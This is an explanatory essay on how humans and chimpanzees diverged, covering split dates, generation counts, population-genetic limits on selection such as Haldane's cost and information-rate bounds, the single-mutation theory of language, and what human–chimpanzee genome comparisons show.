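# From Ape to Human Intelligence: Few Genetic Changes, a Large Gap in Accomplishment, and What Lies Between

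## What is being compared, and what would count as a discontinuity

Humans and chimpanzees descend from one population of apes that lived about six million years ago. Wild chimpanzees today fish for termites with plant stems and crack nuts with stones. Humans farm, write and build cities, and in 1969 they landed two people on the Moon. Since the nineteenth century, scholars have argued about how the two lineages came to differ so much in a short time by evolutionary standards. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite this difference when they argue about how fast machines might improve.

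Biologists call the ancestral population the last common ancestor of the two lineages. Every species on the human side of the split, living or extinct, is a hominin, and *Homo sapiens* is the only one alive. The living species on the other side are the chimpanzee and the bonobo, which diverged from each other much later and are equally related to humans.

### Chimpanzees are cousins

A living chimpanzee is not the last common ancestor, because its lineage has been evolving for exactly as long as the human one. Researchers can't observe the ancestor, so they have to infer what it could do. If all the great apes and humans share a trait that monkeys lack, the simplest explanation is that they inherited it from a common ancestor, since otherwise the trait must have arisen several times. The book chapter *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) uses this reasoning, called parsimony, to treat the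 living great apes as the best available model of the ancestor's mind. In *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, the archaeologist Alastair Key (2026) likewise credits the earliest hominins with tool use at about the level of living chimpanzees.

Inferring the ancestor's traits from the chimpanzee's can go wrong, and the hand is a good example. Humans have long thumbs relative to their fingers, which helps them pinch small objects firmly, and chimpanzees do not. Key thinks the ancestor probably already had a relatively long thumb, in which case the proportions changed in the chimpanzee's lineage rather than in hominins. The same ambiguity applies to every mental test that a child passes and a chimpanzee fails, because hominins may have gained the ability or the chimpanzee's ancestors may have lost it.

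### Genes, mutations and selection

An ape's genome is a DNA sequence of about three billion chemical letters, called bases. A gene usually means a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as the pattern for a protein. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, counted between 22,114 and 23,735 such genes in each of the ape species they sequenced. Most of the genome does not code for proteins. Some of the rest is regulatory DNA, which controls when, where and how strongly a gene is active. A liver cell and a brain cell carry the same genes but differ because different ones are switched on, so a change in regulatory DNA can alter how a brain grows without changing any protein.

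A mutation is a change in DNA that offspring inherit but their parents did not. Science News reported that a group led by the geneticist McVean compared parents with offspring in a captive chimpanzee family and calculated that each chimpanzee born in the wild carries about 69 new mutations. Most have no detectable effect. When a population has more than one version of the same stretch of DNA, each version is called an allele.

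In natural selection, alleles become more common because their bearers leave more surviving offspring. A well-known case is the sickle-cell allele, which changes the blood protein haemoglobin and protects against malaria. Key recounts how West African farmers cleared forest for their crops, mosquitoes multiplied, and selection then favoured the allele among those farmers. Their learned practice had unintentionally changed which genes helped them leave more surviving offspring.

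### How long ago, and how many generations

Geneticists date the split from the differences between the two genomes. Mutations accumulate on both lineages, so the genomes drift further apart the longer they have been separate. Part of the difference is older than the split, though, because members of the ancestral population already carried different alleles. Langergraber, Prüfer and colleagues (2012), in *Generation times in wild chimpanzees and gorillas suggest earlier divergence times*, describe the calculation, which in symbols is:

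T = (d − a) / 2μ

Here T is the time since the split in years, d is the share of DNA sites at which a human and a chimpanzee differ, a is the share attributable to variation within the ancestral population, and μ is the number of mutations per site per year. The 2 is there because both lineages mutate. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information Minimizes the Difference* estimates a total of about 0.00625 changes per site on each lineage, of which about 0.00473 came after the split. The changes since the split would take 4.7 million years to build up at one mutation per billion sites per year, or 9.5 million years at half that rate.

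So the estimated date of the human–chimpanzee split depends heavily on the mutation rate. Older studies calculated the rate from genetic differences between species, using fossils to date when those species split. Langergraber and colleagues object that this is circular, and they started instead from mutations counted directly in human families, between 0.97 and 1.36 per hundred million sites per generation. Converted to years, that is roughly half the older rate, and it moved the split back to between 7 and 13 million years ago. But *Human Germline Mutation and the Erratic Evolutionary Clock* applies a family-based rate to humans and orangutans and gets a divergence 31 million years ago, which is hard to reconcile with the fossils. The most likely explanation is that the mutation rate was higher in the past, which would make the estimated human–chimpanzee split more recent again.

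Using the most complete genomes now available, Yoo and colleagues give a fairly recent date for the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages, 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. In *Parting ways*, d'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues (2026) collected 202 published estimates, which run from 1.3 to 14 million years, and pooled those based on whole genomes to get 8.0 million, with a range of about 7.3 to 8.7 million. Their collection stops in 2023, so it leaves out the newer genomes, and because the pooled studies share assumptions, the average is less certain than its narrow range suggests. The fossil *Sahelanthropus*, from Chad, may support their earlier date. It is about 7.2 million years old, and the split must be older still if it belongs to either lineage, but that is disputed. Six million years is a reasonable round figure, though eight would surprise few specialists.

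For evolution the number of generations matters more than the number of years, because selection can only work as offspring replace parents. Allendorf and Ryman (2026), in *Generation Length*, define a generation's length as the average age of parents when their offspring are born, and criticize the many studies that use other measures, such as the age at first birth, which is shorter. Langergraber and colleagues identified the parents of 226 offspring in eight communities of wild chimpanzees and found a generation length of 24.6 years. For humans they cite about 29 years, from surveys of hunter-gatherer societies and modern countries. Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, used old mutations to estimate a human average of 26.9 years, give or take 3.4. Their method works because the mix of mutations that parents pass on changes with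 their age.

None of this directly measures the ancestor's generation time. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information* cites an estimate of 26.3 years, reconstructed from living species, and notes that other researchers often assume 15 to 20. Six million years at 25 years per generation gives 240,000 generations on each lineage. Other reasonable inputs change the count as follows.

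| Date of the split | 20-year generations | 25-year generations | 29-year generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million years (youngest date from Yoo and colleagues) | 275,000 | 220,000 | 190,000 |
| 6 million years (round figure) | 300,000 | 240,000 | 207,000 |
| 8 million years (pooled date from d'Oliveira Coelho and colleagues) | 400,000 | 320,000 | 276,000 |

The number of generations can also be estimated without knowing how long each one lasted. Dividing the 0.00473 changes per site by the human mutation rate per generation gives between 350,000 and 490,000 generations. This calculation assumes that the rate per generation stayed the same, which the orangutan result gives reason to doubt. Published work uses similar figures. *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes*, a genetic simulation study, divides 7 million years by 20 years per generation to get 350,000. The highest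 and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about two and a half, and all are a few hundred thousand generations.

The earliest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. That is 132,000 generations if a generation lasts 25 years, or 114,000 if it lasts 29. Key thinks it very unlikely that archaeologists have found the first tools ever made, and a statistical model dates the start of deliberate stone flaking to nearer 3.9 million years ago, or about 156,000 generations at 25 years each. Hominins have therefore been making stone tools for more than half of the six million years since the split. The first civilisations, by contrast, arose only about 250 generations ago on the timescale of Wang and colleagues, so almost everything that separates nut-cracking from the Moon landing happened in roughly the last thousandth of the time since the split.

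### Genes, ability and accomplishment

"The gap" between apes and humans can mean a gap in genes, in underlying ability or in accomplishment. The genetic gap is the set of DNA differences between the species. Underlying ability is what an individual mind can learn and work out, apart from what its society has handed down. Accomplishment is what a species achieves, including everything its members learn from earlier generations.

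These gaps can differ in size and open at different times. People went from being unable to build an aeroplane in 1869 to walking on the Moon in 1969. That is about four generations, far too few for the genes behind human intelligence to have changed much, so accomplishment rose enormously with almost no genetic change. Genetic separation also does not track ability closely. Yoo and colleagues date the orangutan's split from the African apes to 18 or 19 million years ago, about three times as far back as the split between humans and chimpanzees. Yet *The Evolution of Intelligence* reports fairly strong agreement among primatologists that orangutans and chimpanzees share one broad grade of intelligence.

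The size of the gap in accomplishment also depends on which humans are compared with chimpanzees. In his lecture slides *why are we so odd?*, Derek Penn quotes the primatologist William McGrew, who found the technological gap between chimpanzees and human foragers "surprisingly narrow". Penn disagrees, but the remark is at least arguable as a claim about toolkits. A forager's equipment is far closer to a chimpanzee's than a rocket is, even though foragers and rocket engineers have the same kind of brain.

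Underlying ability is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers can sequence genes and excavate evidence of accomplishments, but upbringing has already shaped any mind they test. *The Evolution of Intelligence* points out that what a great ape can do, like what a human can do, varies greatly with how that individual developed and what it learned. Comparing a chimpanzee raised in a bare cage with a child raised in a talkative household therefore mixes differences in upbringing with differences between species.

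### Fast, large, different in kind, discontinuous

People arguing about human origins often conflate four different claims. A change is fast if a lot happened per generation. It is large if the start and end points are far apart, however long it took. Two minds differ in kind if one has a capacity that the other lacks altogether. A change is discontinuous if it went from one state to another with no intermediate stages.

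A difference in kind can arise gradually. A five-year-old who tells stories differs in kind from a newborn who has no words, but the child passes through every stage in between. All genetic change is discontinuous in the trivial sense that a base has either changed or not, but a single mutation usually has no effect on the animal. To count as a discontinuity here, a change would have to be a jump in something that matters. In genes, it would be one mutation, or very few, that accounted for most of the change from an ape's mind to a human one. In underlying ability, it would be a capacity that appeared in full, with no hominin ever having had part of it. In accomplishment, it would be a leap in what hominins made and did, without simpler versions leading up to it.

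The lack of living intermediates between chimpanzees and humans is weak evidence of a jump. Key counts up to 15 hominin species, all now extinct, that lived during at least part of the Oldowan, an early tradition of stone flaking. If several had survived, the difference between chimpanzees and humans might look gradual. Missing fossils are not much better evidence. d'Oliveira Coelho and colleagues note that for the period from 9 to 7.2 million years ago, Africa has a single geological formation with about 200 vertebrate fossils. A slow change during such a gap would look sudden to anyone comparing fossils from before and after it.

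Whether a change counts as abrupt also depends on which quantities are plotted against each other. A pan of water heated at sea level from 20 °C stays liquid until it reaches 100 °C, when it starts turning to steam, which takes up about 1,600 times the space. The volume jumps when plotted against temperature, but it rises gradually when plotted against the heat added, because the steam forms bit by bit as the heat goes in. Boiling the whole pan away takes more than five times as much heat as bringing it from freezing to the boiling point.

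The same could hold for minds. Genes might change in many small steps while some ability stays useless until it crosses a threshold. Ability might also improve slowly with little effect on accomplishment until individuals learn well enough to keep what their parents knew and add to it, after which accomplishment might rise quickly. An abrupt rise in what hominins achieved is therefore, by itself, poor evidence of an abrupt change in their brains or DNA. Likewise, a long list of small genetic changes does not prove that ability grew evenly.

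### Darwin's claim

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that the difference in mental power between humans and other animals "is enormous" but "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". He was answering the objection that humans so greatly exceed every other animal in mental power that the theory of their descent from animals must contain some error. Darwin agreed that the difference was great, and wrote that it would remain immense even if an ape had been improved as far as the dog has been from the wolf. He defended his claim that it was one of degree by going through the mental powers one by one, from the emotions, curiosity and imitation through memory and reason to tools and language, and looking for at least the beginnings of each in other animals.

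One of his arguments confuses accomplishment with ability. To show how wide the gap was even at its narrowest, he compared an ape with "one of the lowest savages", someone whose language had no word for a number above four. Victorian Britons commonly ranked peoples this way. Even apart from the ranking, the inference is bad, because people learn number words from their society. A child born to speakers of that language but brought up in London would have counted like any other Londoner.

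Darwin knew nothing about genes, and his claim was about minds. It implies that apes should show at least a rudiment of every human mental power, and that extinct hominins should have fallen somewhere between apes and modern humans, but not that the change was slow or that the genetic steps were all the same size. A mental power with no rudiment in any other animal would be strong evidence against the claim. Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that reasoning about relations between relations is such a power.

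## Population genetics: how much selection can change in the time available

Any inherited part of the difference between human and ape minds had to arise by mutation and then spread, all within roughly 240,000 generations. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how alleles become more or less common, gives some idea of how much could change in that time. Several well-known calculations suggest that very little could, but most rest on assumptions that probably don't hold for apes. Selection is still slow wherever one change has to wait for another.

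### How one mutation spreads

A new mutation starts in a single individual. Its selection coefficient, s, is the proportional advantage in expected offspring that it gives its bearer. With s = 0.03, or 3%, bearers leave 103 offspring on average for every 100 that others leave. A mutation reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. Two approximations describe its prospects in a population of N individuals:

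Chance of fixation ≈ 2s

Generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

Most beneficial mutations disappear, because at first only a few animals carry them and a leopard or a bad season can kill them all. Suppose each copy leaves a random (Poisson-distributed) number of copies in the next generation, 1 + s on average, and let p be the chance that its line never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all its descendant copies do, so 1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p). For small s, p is approximately 2s.

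A mutation that survives this early risk of being lost spreads more predictably. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + s each generation. For the mutation to spread through the whole population, this ratio has to rise from about 1 : N to about N : 1, a factor of N², which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes mainly about artificial intelligence, applies both formulas in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* to a mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000. The mutation has a 6% chance of fixation and, if it fixes, takes about 768 generations. In a population five times as large it would take about 875, because the time grows with the logarithm of population size. Yudkowsky notes that 3% is a large advantage for a single mutation.

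The 2s rule works only for small advantages. As a commenter pointed out on *Seq Rerun Evolutions Are Stupid But Work Anyways*, a later discussion of the same essay, the rule would give a mutation that multiplied its bearer's offspring by ten a fixation probability of 18, far above the maximum of 1. A fuller formula, (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)), avoids this problem and gives 5.8% for a 3% advantage. As s shrinks to zero, the result approaches 1/(2N), the chance that a mutation with no effect on fitness reaches fixation by luck.

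About 310 mutations with a 3% advantage could spread one after another in 240,000 generations. This number depends more on the size of the advantage than on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population in which chance would have the same influence as in the real one. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane’s Dilemma*, gives an effective size of about 10,000 for recent human history.

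| Advantage (s) | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation, N = 10,000 | Steps end to end | Generations to fixation, N = 100,000 | Steps end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 614 | 391 | 768 | 313 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,842 | 130 | 2,303 | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 18,421 | 13 | 23,026 | 10 |

These times leave out the wait for the mutation to occur. A population of 10,000 has 20,000 copies of each gene. At one mutation per hundred million bases per generation, any particular base mutates somewhere in the population about once in 5,000 generations. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of success, the average wait for a successful one is more than 80,000 generations. Adaptation seldom depends on a change to one particular base, though. Many different mutations can make a bone longer or a brain larger, and a population already contains alleles that become useful when its circumstances change.

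### Changes that depend on one another

The total can be far higher than 310 because several mutations can spread at the same time. One allele can spread through a population because it improves digestion while others spread because they improve hearing or resistance to a parasite. Sexual reproduction brings them together, since a child can inherit one useful allele from its mother and another from its father.

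Mutations have to spread one after another when each is useful only in the presence of the last. In Yudkowsky's example, allele B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals who also have allele A. When 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, and an allele C that needs both must wait until both are common.

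*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) calls this limit serial depth. Complicated organs can still evolve under it. Once A and B are both common, a new version of A may appear that works better but only when B is present, and the organ then fails if either part is missing. But each layer of dependence adds hundreds or thousands of generations. Yudkowsky thinks selection on hominin brains probably intensified, which would speed up each step and let more independent mutations spread at once. Long chains of dependent steps would still be slow, so he is not surprised that a few hundred thousand generations produced no wholly new organ in the human brain.

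The argument is sound, though 310 is not an exact limit on the length of a chain. B can start to spread before A reaches fixation. After about 384 generations, roughly halfway through A's rise, half the population has A and B has an average advantage of 2.5%. This overlap might double the number of dependent steps that fit. But if each step had an advantage of only 0.1%, about ten would fit. Nobody knows how many dependent steps a new brain structure would take, so the need for steps to occur in sequence makes a new structure unlikely without ruling it out. It is a much weaker obstacle to enlarging an existing structure.

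### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that selection could make far fewer changes than this, even if they were independent. For a new allele to replace an old one, bearers of the old one have to leave fewer offspring. If a fraction q of the population still has the old allele, selection removes a fraction sq of the population in that generation, by death or by failure to breed. Haldane added up these "selective deaths" over the whole replacement, which geneticists call a substitution. In the simplest case, where individuals have one copy of each gene, the total is

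C = ln(1/p₀)

where p₀ is the new allele's starting frequency and C counts the deaths in multiples of the population size. The advantage s drops out, because stronger selection removes more individuals per generation for proportionally fewer generations. An allele that starts at one in 1,000 has a cost of 6.9, so replacing the old allele in a population of 1,000 takes 6,900 selective deaths.

Apes have two copies of each gene, and a rare new allele is nearly always paired with an old one. If one copy gives half the benefit of two, the cost doubles. If one copy gives no benefit, the cost for an allele that starts at one in 10,000 rises from 9.2 to about 10,000. Haldane took 30 as a typical cost and supposed that selection could remove 10% of a population in each generation. Each substitution would then require 30/0.1 = 300 generations of selection, so 240,000 generations would allow only 800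 substitutions.

Haldane wrote in the same paper, "I am quite aware that my conclusions will probably need drastic revision". Alice Brues objected in 1964 that selection carries no inherent risk to the species. Animals produce more young than can survive, so many selective deaths would have happened anyway, and selection affects which individuals die.

Haldane assumed that the costs of different substitutions add up. A more damaging reply is that they don't have to, because one animal's death can remove inferior alleles of many genes at once. John Maynard Smith calculated in 1968 that if half of each generation died, and the dead were always those with the fewest beneficial alleles, selection could act on 25,000 or more genes simultaneously. Real deaths never follow that rule exactly, so selection is less efficient than this, but that doesn't mean the costs add up.

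Nelson, who thinks that Haldane's limit still matters, repeats a counterargument from the biologist George Williams. Suppose substitutions are under way at 10,000 genes, each with a 1% advantage, and a typical individual has the inferior version of 1,000 of them. An individual with the superior version of every gene would leave over 23,000 times as many offspring as the typical one, which is impossible for a mammal, but no such individual would exist. If the genes assort independently, nearly everyone has between 900 and 1,100 inferior versions. The fittest member of a population of 10,000 would expect about three times as many offspring as a typical one. A chimpanzee can manage roughly that many, since Nelson estimates that a female could raise 5.5 young in favourable conditions, and she needs two to replace herself and a mate.

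Haldane's other inputs are also uncertain. He assumed the 10% figure. His cost of 30 already allowed for some alleles being fairly common before they became useful, but if an allele starts at a frequency of 10% and one copy gives half the benefit of two, the cost is only 4.6. At that cost, 240,000 generations would allow about 5,200 substitutions, even if they happened one at a time.

Later calculations by people who took the limit seriously also give totals well above 800 substitutions. Nelson calculates that if a mutation's bearers used their full capacity to reproduce, each substitution would take about ten generations, which allows 24,000 substitutions in the time available. In a paper published in 1995, after his death, the geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated that up to 527 beneficial alleles could spread at once in a population of 10,000 with a 10% surplus of offspring. If each gave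 a 1% advantage, there would be time for 130 such rounds, or about 68,000 substitutions. All these figures are based on the assumption that beneficial mutations are plentiful.

The supply of beneficial mutations may matter more than the number of deaths selection requires. Nelson estimates that a population of 10,000 acquires about a million new mutations per generation. He assumes that one in a million is beneficial, an estimate taken from a long-running experiment on gut bacteria. If the average advantage is 0.01%, selection would fix only 50 beneficial mutations in 240,000 generations. With an average advantage of 1%, it would fix 4,750, or 47,500 if one mutation in 100,000 is beneficial. Nobody has good values for the average advantage or the beneficial fraction in apes, so this method can't settle the number of adaptive changes. Geneticists have had to estimate it from genomes.

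Kimura's best-known response to Haldane was to question whether selection caused most substitutions. In 1968 he estimated that mammals had accumulated about one substitution every 1.8 years, hundreds of times faster than Haldane's limit allowed, and concluded that most had no effect on survival. If u neutral mutations arise per genome copy each generation, a population of N diploid individuals acquires 2Nu new ones per generation. Each has a 1/(2N) chance of fixation, so neutral mutations become fixed at a rate of u per generation, whatever the population size. Chance can therefore account for millions of differences without any selective deaths.

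Creationists have used Haldane's figure to argue that apes could not have evolved into humans. In 1993 Walter ReMine argued that ten million years allowed only 1,667 substitutions, too few to account for the difference. His conclusion depends on Haldane's assumptions: that the costs of separate substitutions add up, that selection can remove only about a tenth of each generation, and that useful alleles start out rare. Comparing the result with the whole genetic difference between the species also assumes that selection caused most of that difference. TalkOrigins' *Claim CB121* (2001), part of an archive of replies to creationist arguments, points out that most of the differences probably arose by chance, that some alleles spread because they lay next to useful ones on a chromosome, and that both lineages were accumulating changes. It goes too far in adding that the cost disappears once the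 calculation is corrected, because a species with few offspring does have some limit on how fast it can adapt. However, Haldane's assumptions give no reason to put that limit at 800 changes.

### Information gained per generation

Other researchers have tried to estimate an upper limit on how much new design selection can produce, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. If a species changes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue, selection has added one bit.

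The physicist Robert Worden published a limit of this kind in 1995 and defended it in a postscript, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022). Suppose each mating pair has N offspring (N here is not population size). If two survive to replace their parents, selection can at most choose one offspring out of every N/2, which supplies no more than log₂(N/2) bits of information per generation. This comes to 3 bits for 16 offspring per pair and about 1.3 bits for five. That total has to cover selection on the whole body, including the immune system, the skeleton and the brain.

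Worden's *The Evolution of Language from Social Intelligence* applies the 1995 limit to humans and chimpanzees. He allowed the brain at most 0.1 bits per generation and assumed 350,000 generations since the split, for a total of 35,000 bits. He rounded this to 5,000 bytes, about a page of text. He put the design information in the whole brain at 100,000 bytes or more, so at most 5% of the human brain's design would differ from the chimpanzee's. With 240,000 generations, the total would be 24,000 bits, or 3,000 bytes.

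The figure of 0.1 bits per generation is a weak point. In the postscript, Worden says only that the brain's share should be below 1 bit, and using 1 bit would raise the total tenfold, to 30,000 bytes. The postscript also equates two million years with 10,000 generations, but at 25 years each there would be 80,000. Correcting this doesn't hurt his case that language evolved slowly, because it gives language eight times as many generations to evolve. But at 1 bit per generation, the limit would then allow 80,000 bits of new design over those two million years instead of 10,000. His comparison with the whole history of animal brains still holds, since two million years is less than 1% of 540 million. However, unless selection built brains at a fairly steady rate, that comparison doesn't show that the human additions were small.

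In 1999 another physicist, David MacKay, reached a very different limit. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome consists of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation and the less fit half dies. Without sex, the population gains about one bit per generation. With sex, each child gets a fresh mixture of its parents' bits, so individuals continue to differ in fitness by an amount proportional to the square root of G. Removing the less fit half then raises average fitness by a similar amount. For a genome of a hundred million bits, the gain is on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

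Worden's main objection is that the effects of genes don't add up like this. An enzyme works only if it folds correctly, and a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails. The objection holds for mutations that break something, but when many alleles each change fitness by 1 per cent or less, multiplying their effects gives nearly the same answer as adding them. Nelson also notes that most heritable variation in mammalian fitness comes from largely independent genetic differences.

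Worden also describes a trait that needs 40 bits and evolves in ten stages, each with a 2% advantage. Each stage takes about 130 generations, and he assumes that one must finish before the next begins, so the trait takes 1,300. He can't see how sex would speed this up, but it would if the stages didn't depend on one another, because all ten could then spread together in about 130 generations.

How much selection can change a genome depends greatly on how much its genes interact. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, compare two extremes in a standard model, starting from a random genome of five million bases. If no bases interact, selection eventually changes about three quarters of them and arrives at the best possible genome. If every base affects the value of every other, evolution gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations,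 because any further single change does harm. Real genomes lie between these extremes. Peck and Waxman also show that researchers still disagree about how to measure the information that selection creates, which partly explains why Worden and MacKay got such different answers.

The most general result so far is a proof by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They compare the outcomes a population could reach under selection with those it could reach by chance alone, and define information as the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The gain per generation is then at most

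k × N × C

N is population size again, and C measures how much fitness varies among individuals. k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The proof covers populations with recombination and interacting genes. It applies to bodies and behaviour as well as DNA, because traits can't contain more information about past selection than the population's genes do.

This limit is about N times the early ones. Kimura, in 1961, and Worden had both used models without chance, in which selection has to control every step. For example, to guarantee that a new allele spreads to the whole population, only its carriers can breed. The allele then reaches fixation in one generation, and selection gains one bit per unit of C. If selection only slightly changes the allele's odds and leaves the rest to chance, it can gain up to N bits per unit of C. Chris Watkins, a computer scientist,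 had already found that sexual species can achieve the greatest adaptive complexity with very long genomes in which selection only weakly determines each element.

A simulation by Hledík and colleagues illustrates how weak effects combine. They simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes that each slightly affected the same trait. Selection maintained 0.088 bits of information at each gene and 88 bits in the trait, with very little variation in fitness. They also calculated that the general limit would permit 600 bits per generation in a population of 10,000 with modest variation in fitness. Over 240,000 generations, that would be 144 million bits, or 18 million bytes, compared with the 3,000 bytes that Worden's rate for the brain allows.

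Hominins almost certainly gained far less than 18 million bytes. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that selection ran so efficiently for so long, since some of it was probably strong and some reversed earlier changes. New mutations also arrive slowly. In their example with recurring mutation, information builds up over a number of generations comparable to one divided by the mutation rate, or about a hundred million for humans. Another attempt to set a firm limit also failed. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky once calculated a maximum of 25 megabytes for the human genome, but a computer simulation contradicted his result. Worden may still be right that human and chimpanzee brains share most of their design, but his speed limit can't establish it.

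### Did one mutation give humans language?

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argue that the essential part of language appeared all at once. They say this part is an operation called Merge, which joins two items into a unit that can be joined to something else. "Red" and "boat" make "red boat", which can become part of a longer phrase, and so on without limit. In a 2014 paper with Johan Bolhuis and Ian Tattersall, they dated the language faculty to within the last 200,000 years and wrote that humans acquired it "in a single, rapid, emergent event".

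Berwick and Chomsky argue at greater length in *Why Only Us* (2016) that a small change in the brain's wiring could have supplied Merge, which they consider so simple that a mind either has it or lacks it. They propose that Merge first improved private thought and planning, so it could have helped even a single bearer. If it had helped only with communication, the first person with Merge would have had nobody to talk to, and an allele for it would have faced the same problem as allele B without A.

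Worden tries to rule this out by probability. He supposes that Merge needed 24 bits of new brain design, so a random change would have a 1 in 2²⁴ chance of producing it. In a breeding population of about 10,000, or 2¹³, the chance that someone gets it is 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹¹. He says an account can safely be dismissed if it needs an event with a probability below one in a billion. But 2⁻¹¹ is 1 in 2,048, and it covers only one generation. Over 200,000 years, or 8,000 generations, the mutation would be expected to appear about four times. If it gave a 20% advantage, each appearance would have about a one in three chance of spreading, so the mutation would probably have spread at least once.

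The chance that the mutation appears at all depends heavily on how many bits of new design it contains. At 40 bits, the chance is about 1 in 16,000 over 200,000 years. Worden adds that anything under 24 bits would be remarkably little new design for something so important. But Berwick and Chomsky already think the change was small, so this point doesn't refute them.

A better objection is that a late date for language doesn't require a single mutation. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 614 generations to reach fixation, so 13 could reach it one after another in 8,000 generations, and many more could if they spread at the same time.

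In a 2020 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Bart de Boer and colleagues compared evolution through one large mutation with evolution through many small ones. They found that a mutation with a huge advantage is much more likely to spread if it occurs, but so much less likely to occur that a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects is more probable. By the fixation formula, a mutation with a 20% advantage has about a 33% chance of fixation, against 4% for one with a 2% advantage, and it contributes ten times as much if it becomes fixed. Small mutations therefore contribute more in total once they are about 84 times as common as large ones. Nobody has measured that ratio for mutations affecting language, but random changes to a working brain seem far more likely to improve it slightly than greatly.

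The idea that language evolved gradually is much older than this calculation. In *Natural Language and Natural Selection*, Pinker and Bloom (1990) argued that language evolved by ordinary natural selection, as other complex abilities did. In a second article, Worden (2022) proposes that words came first and grammar later, through small extensions of abilities that other primates already had.

In *PLOS Biology* in 2019, Pedro Tiago Martins and Cedric Boeckx answered the claim that nobody can have half of Merge. They accept that the operation may be mathematically indivisible, but argue that we can't infer from this how many evolutionary steps led to it. For example, Merge might have needed better memory for sequences and new connections between brain regions, each useful for something else before grammar existed. One last mutation could then have made Merge possible, but only in a population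 where the earlier ones had already spread.

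## Genome comparisons: how many differences there are and how many matter

By most calculations, selection could have made thousands of useful changes in a few hundred thousand generations. By comparing complete genomes, geneticists have counted tens of millions of changes that did happen. Nearly all of them probably do nothing, so most of the work is separating the few useful ones from the rest.

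### What "99% the same" measured

In 1975, decades before either genome was sequenced, Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson estimated that the average human protein is more than 99% identical to its chimpanzee counterpart. They doubted that so few protein changes could account for the differences between the two species, and proposed that the important changes were in gene regulation.

The best-known figure for DNA came thirty years later, from *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005). The consortium sequenced the DNA of a captive male called Clint and compared it with the human sequence. It could match about 2.4 billion bases with confidence, and 1.23% of them differed. Some of those differences would disappear if another chimpanzee or person were used, because members of each species also differ from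 one another. Allowing for this, the consortium put the fixed difference between the species at 1.06% or less.

Its full catalogue held about 35 million single-base substitutions and about 5 million insertions and deletions, in which one genome has a stretch of DNA that the other lacks. Because insertions and deletions are longer, about 1.5% of each species' main, gene-bearing DNA is missing from the other. Counting every inserted or deleted base along with the substitutions could already have put the total difference at around 4%.

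Most of these changes look like the result of mutation and chance. For instance, the Y chromosome differs by 1.9% and the X by only 0.94%, probably because sperm-producing cells divide more often than egg-producing cells and so pick up more copying errors. The Y is more exposed to these errors because it always comes from a father, while an X does only a third of the time.

### The DNA that does not line up

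The 2005 sequence was a draft in many fragments, and repetitive DNA was hard to place because identical fragments fit in many positions. By 2025, Yoo and colleagues could read three quarters of their ape chromosomes from end to end. Across all the apes they compared, between 12.5% and 27.3% of one ape's genome had no simple one-to-one match in another's.

In one human-chimpanzee alignment in Yoo and colleagues' supplement, 10.7% of the human genome is unmatched, not counting the sex chromosomes. About 1.3% of bases differ in the part that does match. The old figure therefore still holds for the DNA it described, but the new genomes include a large amount of DNA it left out.

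Much of the added DNA is short sequences repeated thousands of times, especially near the ends of chromosomes and at the centromeres, where the two copies of a dividing chromosome are held together. Some is long duplicated segments. Repeats of all kinds make up more than half of an ape genome, and they grow and shrink easily because one copying error can add or remove thousands of bases. The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025) shows how this affects percentages, using a stretch of 60 bases that contains one substitution and one nine-base insertion. The difference is 3.3% if the insertion counts as one mutation and 16.7% if each inserted base is counted.

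Comparisons within a species show how little the unmatched share says about function. In the same alignment, a second human genome leaves 6.4% of the first unmatched. Two gorilla genomes, compared by another method, differ by 13.8% on this measure. The choice of software also matters a great deal:

| Share of the human genome without a one-to-one match | First alignment program | Second alignment program |
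|---|---|---|
| In a chimpanzee | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| In another human | 6.8% | 11.0% |

An anonymous referee called the measure "very difficult to interpret" in the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the paper. If a gene has one copy in one species and two in another, for example, it isn't clear whether the second copy should count as a gap. The team agreed that the measure mixes real mutations with the limits of alignment software, and shortened the passage. The Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, still announced that the 1% figure had been refuted. According to The Panda's Thumb, the institute's writer Casey Luskin reproduced a chart from the supplement without the lower half, which showed the variation within species. He later restored the missing half.

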